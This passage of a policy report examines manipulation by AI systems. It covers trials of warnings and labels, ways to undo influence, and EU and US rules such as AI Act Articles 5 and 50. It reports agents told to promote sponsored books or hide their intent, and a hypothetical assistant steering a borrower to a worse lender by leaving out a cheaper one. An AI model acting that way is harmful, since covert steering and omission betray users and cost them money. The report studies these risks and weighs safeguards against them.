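*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for warnings and labels. In this commercial trial, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive after the experiment, and one in five books was selected at random to be sponsored. On an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With an AI agent instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people that the agent would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. The drop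 from 61.2% could be due to chance.

The trials use different scales, but most of their results can be expressed as the share of the influence that each measure removed.

| What people saw | Trial | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detectable |
| The same label with the chatbot's instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half |
| General warning that AI systems can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | About 46% |
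| Alerts naming the tactic and the hidden aim | Smith and colleagues | 78% |
| Alerts naming the tactic | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Unknown, because nobody measured the same choices without steering |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Salvi and colleagues | About 14% of the rise above chance |

The 14% is uncertain, but the upper end of its margin of error is only about 30%. Knowing the motive can therefore halve the influence in a political conversation but barely reduce it in a shop.

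One likely reason is that people in the political trials already had views and could resist by keeping them, while people looking for a book had no such view. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. People who had talked to a persuasive agent were about as willing as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. In the Paris experiment, by contrast, anyone who paused to look up the two hotels could see that the assistant was promoting the worse one. Ruth resembles the book buyers, but she can compare the price of her loan. A warning would probably help her most if it included the credit union's 9% rate.

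### One sitting at a time

Each of these trials measured people's views or choices during a single sitting or straight after it, so the results can't show whether a warning still works weeks later, in the twentieth session. People tend to stop noticing warnings that keep appearing, a possibility raised in the papers on the label trial, the dog and DISARM. At the false-alarm rate in the Paris experiment, the dog would raise about 90 false alarms over Ruth's forty sessions, with ten harmless replies in each, and she would probably have closed it by May. It might be better to save the warning for when she is about to sign, since she signs only once.

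Slow influence may also be harder for alerts to detect. When Salvi and colleagues told their agent to conceal its intent, fewer users chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% of users reported noticing any bias.

The warning trials suggest that users noticing the slant and discounting it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the effect of covert argument in the eight-week experiment and that of one open conversation. Even if awareness halved the effect, as it did in the political trials, covert argument that went unnoticed would have had only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

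### Undoing an effect

Opinions partly recover by themselves once the influence stops. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues returned to people who had talked to AI systems or human persuaders 5 to 10 months earlier. The AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Changes in moral judgements may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports shifts that persisted for more than two weeks, though its comparisons involved fewer than 50 people each. If an assistant repeats its influence every few days, the effect has no time to fade, so the provider has to stop the influence before opinions can recover.

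Active correction can be faster. Costello and colleagues had an AI system argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them and had another copy of the model rebut each false claim. In the first study, the AI's arguments raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than when they arrived. In a second study, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level. A correction can therefore push people past their original view, which was welcome for conspiracy theories but would be a problem if that view had been reasonable.

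These new beliefs were only minutes old, whereas *Just the Facts* (2026) concerns people who already believed in a conspiracy theory. Their average belief was 80.5 on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with an AI system lowered it to 65.9. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, so most still leaned towards the theory. A single corrective message achieved an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to about 100%. A provider could therefore achieve much of this effect with one well-written message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which the effects of such conversations lasted for weeks.

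A view that Ruth formed over six months is probably more like these older beliefs than like one planted a few minutes earlier. There is also no false claim to rebut, so a correction would have to supply what her assistant left out, such as the credit union's rate and a count of how often Northgate came first.

The timing of disclosure may also matter. At the end of the DISARM trial, Smith and colleagues told all participants about the agent's hidden aim. People who had seen alerts during the conversation still rated its advice lower than people who had only now learned of the aim. They may only have been sticking to their earlier ratings, but the result does not support the idea that an explanation afterwards is as good as a warning at the time.

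Undoing the effects of manipulation involves the agents as well as the person. If the budget assistant's notes list Northgate as Ruth's preferred lender, the shopping agent that reads those notes may keep recommending Northgate after the provider has fixed the assistant. Someone would have to correct the notes and any copies that other agents have made.

### When the person now endorses the new view

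Salvi and colleagues later told their participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again between their book and a dollar. About 35% had kept their book the first time. In the groups with a persuasive agent, that share fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have come to like the book, or they may not have thought a dollar was worth reconsidering for. People who had seen the labels and the warning changed their minds as often as people who hadn't.

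If Ruth also stands by her choice, restoring her earlier view would mean influencing her again, by persuading her to give up her current opinion for one she might have abandoned anyway. A provider can instead restore her information and options. It can show her the full record, including the missing lender, and either let her leave the loan without a penalty or refund the $400. Neither step requires anyone to decide what Ruth should think. If she sees the record, can leave at no cost and still prefers Northgate, her approval is much better evidence than before.

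Disclosure works less well for attachment, where there may be no missing fact to reveal. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. They recommend changing the relationship over time, giving users control over the companion's memory and healthy ways to disengage. Cutting off a companion overnight would stop its influence but could cause the grief these measures are meant to prevent.

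### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The law can require any of these corrections, but most current rules deal with a single system and with serious harm or missing notices.

| Rule | Slow influence | Unintended influence | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Covered if the harm becomes significant | Probably covered, though lawyers disagree | Difficult to prove against any one company |
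| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires notice by the first interaction | Requires the same notice | Requires notice from each provider, but not of links between them |
| New York and California companion laws | Some repeated reminders | Cover suicidal crises whatever the cause | Treat each companion separately |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Covered in principle | Unclear | Each company assesses its own model |
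| Google DeepMind's threshold | Covered in principle | Covered, because it measures capability | Applies to one model at a time |

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, it prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. It has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law firm Freshfields notes that significant harm can be financial. Ruth's debt could count as an economic vulnerability.

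The ban covers slow influence, since the Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. It is harder to say whether a $400 loss counts as significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament had the ban widened to cover harm to groups. A regulator could therefore argue that 100,000 borrowers who each lost $400 had together suffered a significant harm of $40 million, though the company would reply that no single borrower was badly hurt.

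Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent. The Future of Privacy Forum says it covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended that effect. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as banning purposefully manipulative techniques only if the provider or deployer intends significant harm. The preamble supports the broader reading, since it states that an intention to cause significant harm is not necessary. But the word "purposefully" must have some legal effect, and it is hard to apply to a manipulative tendency that emerged from training on users' approval. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the matter.

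The ban is weakest against several agents because it applies only if a system causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. If four assistants all recommended Northgate and it was the wrong loan for Ruth, the four companies could all argue, perhaps correctly, that she would have chosen it anyway because of the other three.

### Rules that require a notice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to chatbots since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list manipulation at scale among the risks it should reduce. Providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The law firm William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* says the draft guidelines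 interpreted this exception narrowly. Article 50 requires transparency about AI but doesn't restrict what AI can be used for, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

Under this duty, Ruth would get four notices in March that she is talking to AI systems, which she already knew. The label trial suggests that they would do nothing to protect her. The duty is more useful where people don't know, as on the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers' accounts posed as humans. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data, explain how they target people. A similar rule for assistants would reveal a referral fee from Northgate, but not a lean that nobody paid for or the fact that four assistants share one model.

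American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that the companion isn't human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so it would not apply to the one at Ruth's bank.

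Reminders have the same weakness as labels. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* notes that disclosure duties may not apply once it is obvious that a companion is an AI. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that required reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, but it is plausible because the teenagers who grieved for their companions knew they were artificial. Both state laws define a companion partly by its capacity to sustain a relationship over time, but neither requires the operator to check how users change during that relationship.

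### Thresholds for models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A slow political campaign through a popular assistant fits this definition well. An assistant's bias towards one lender might not, because "strategic" suggests a plan and the stakes of a personal loan are small.

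Companies' own frameworks vary more. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model meets this threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with them, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour and use. Anthropic considered persuasion for its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024 but left it out because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

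An advantage of a capability threshold over a test of intent is that a company can measure what a model can do without deciding what it is trying to do. But these thresholds are meant to identify models that could cause a catastrophe, and an assistant needs very little skill to leave out a credit union. It could remain far below Google DeepMind's threshold and still cost each of a million borrowers $400.
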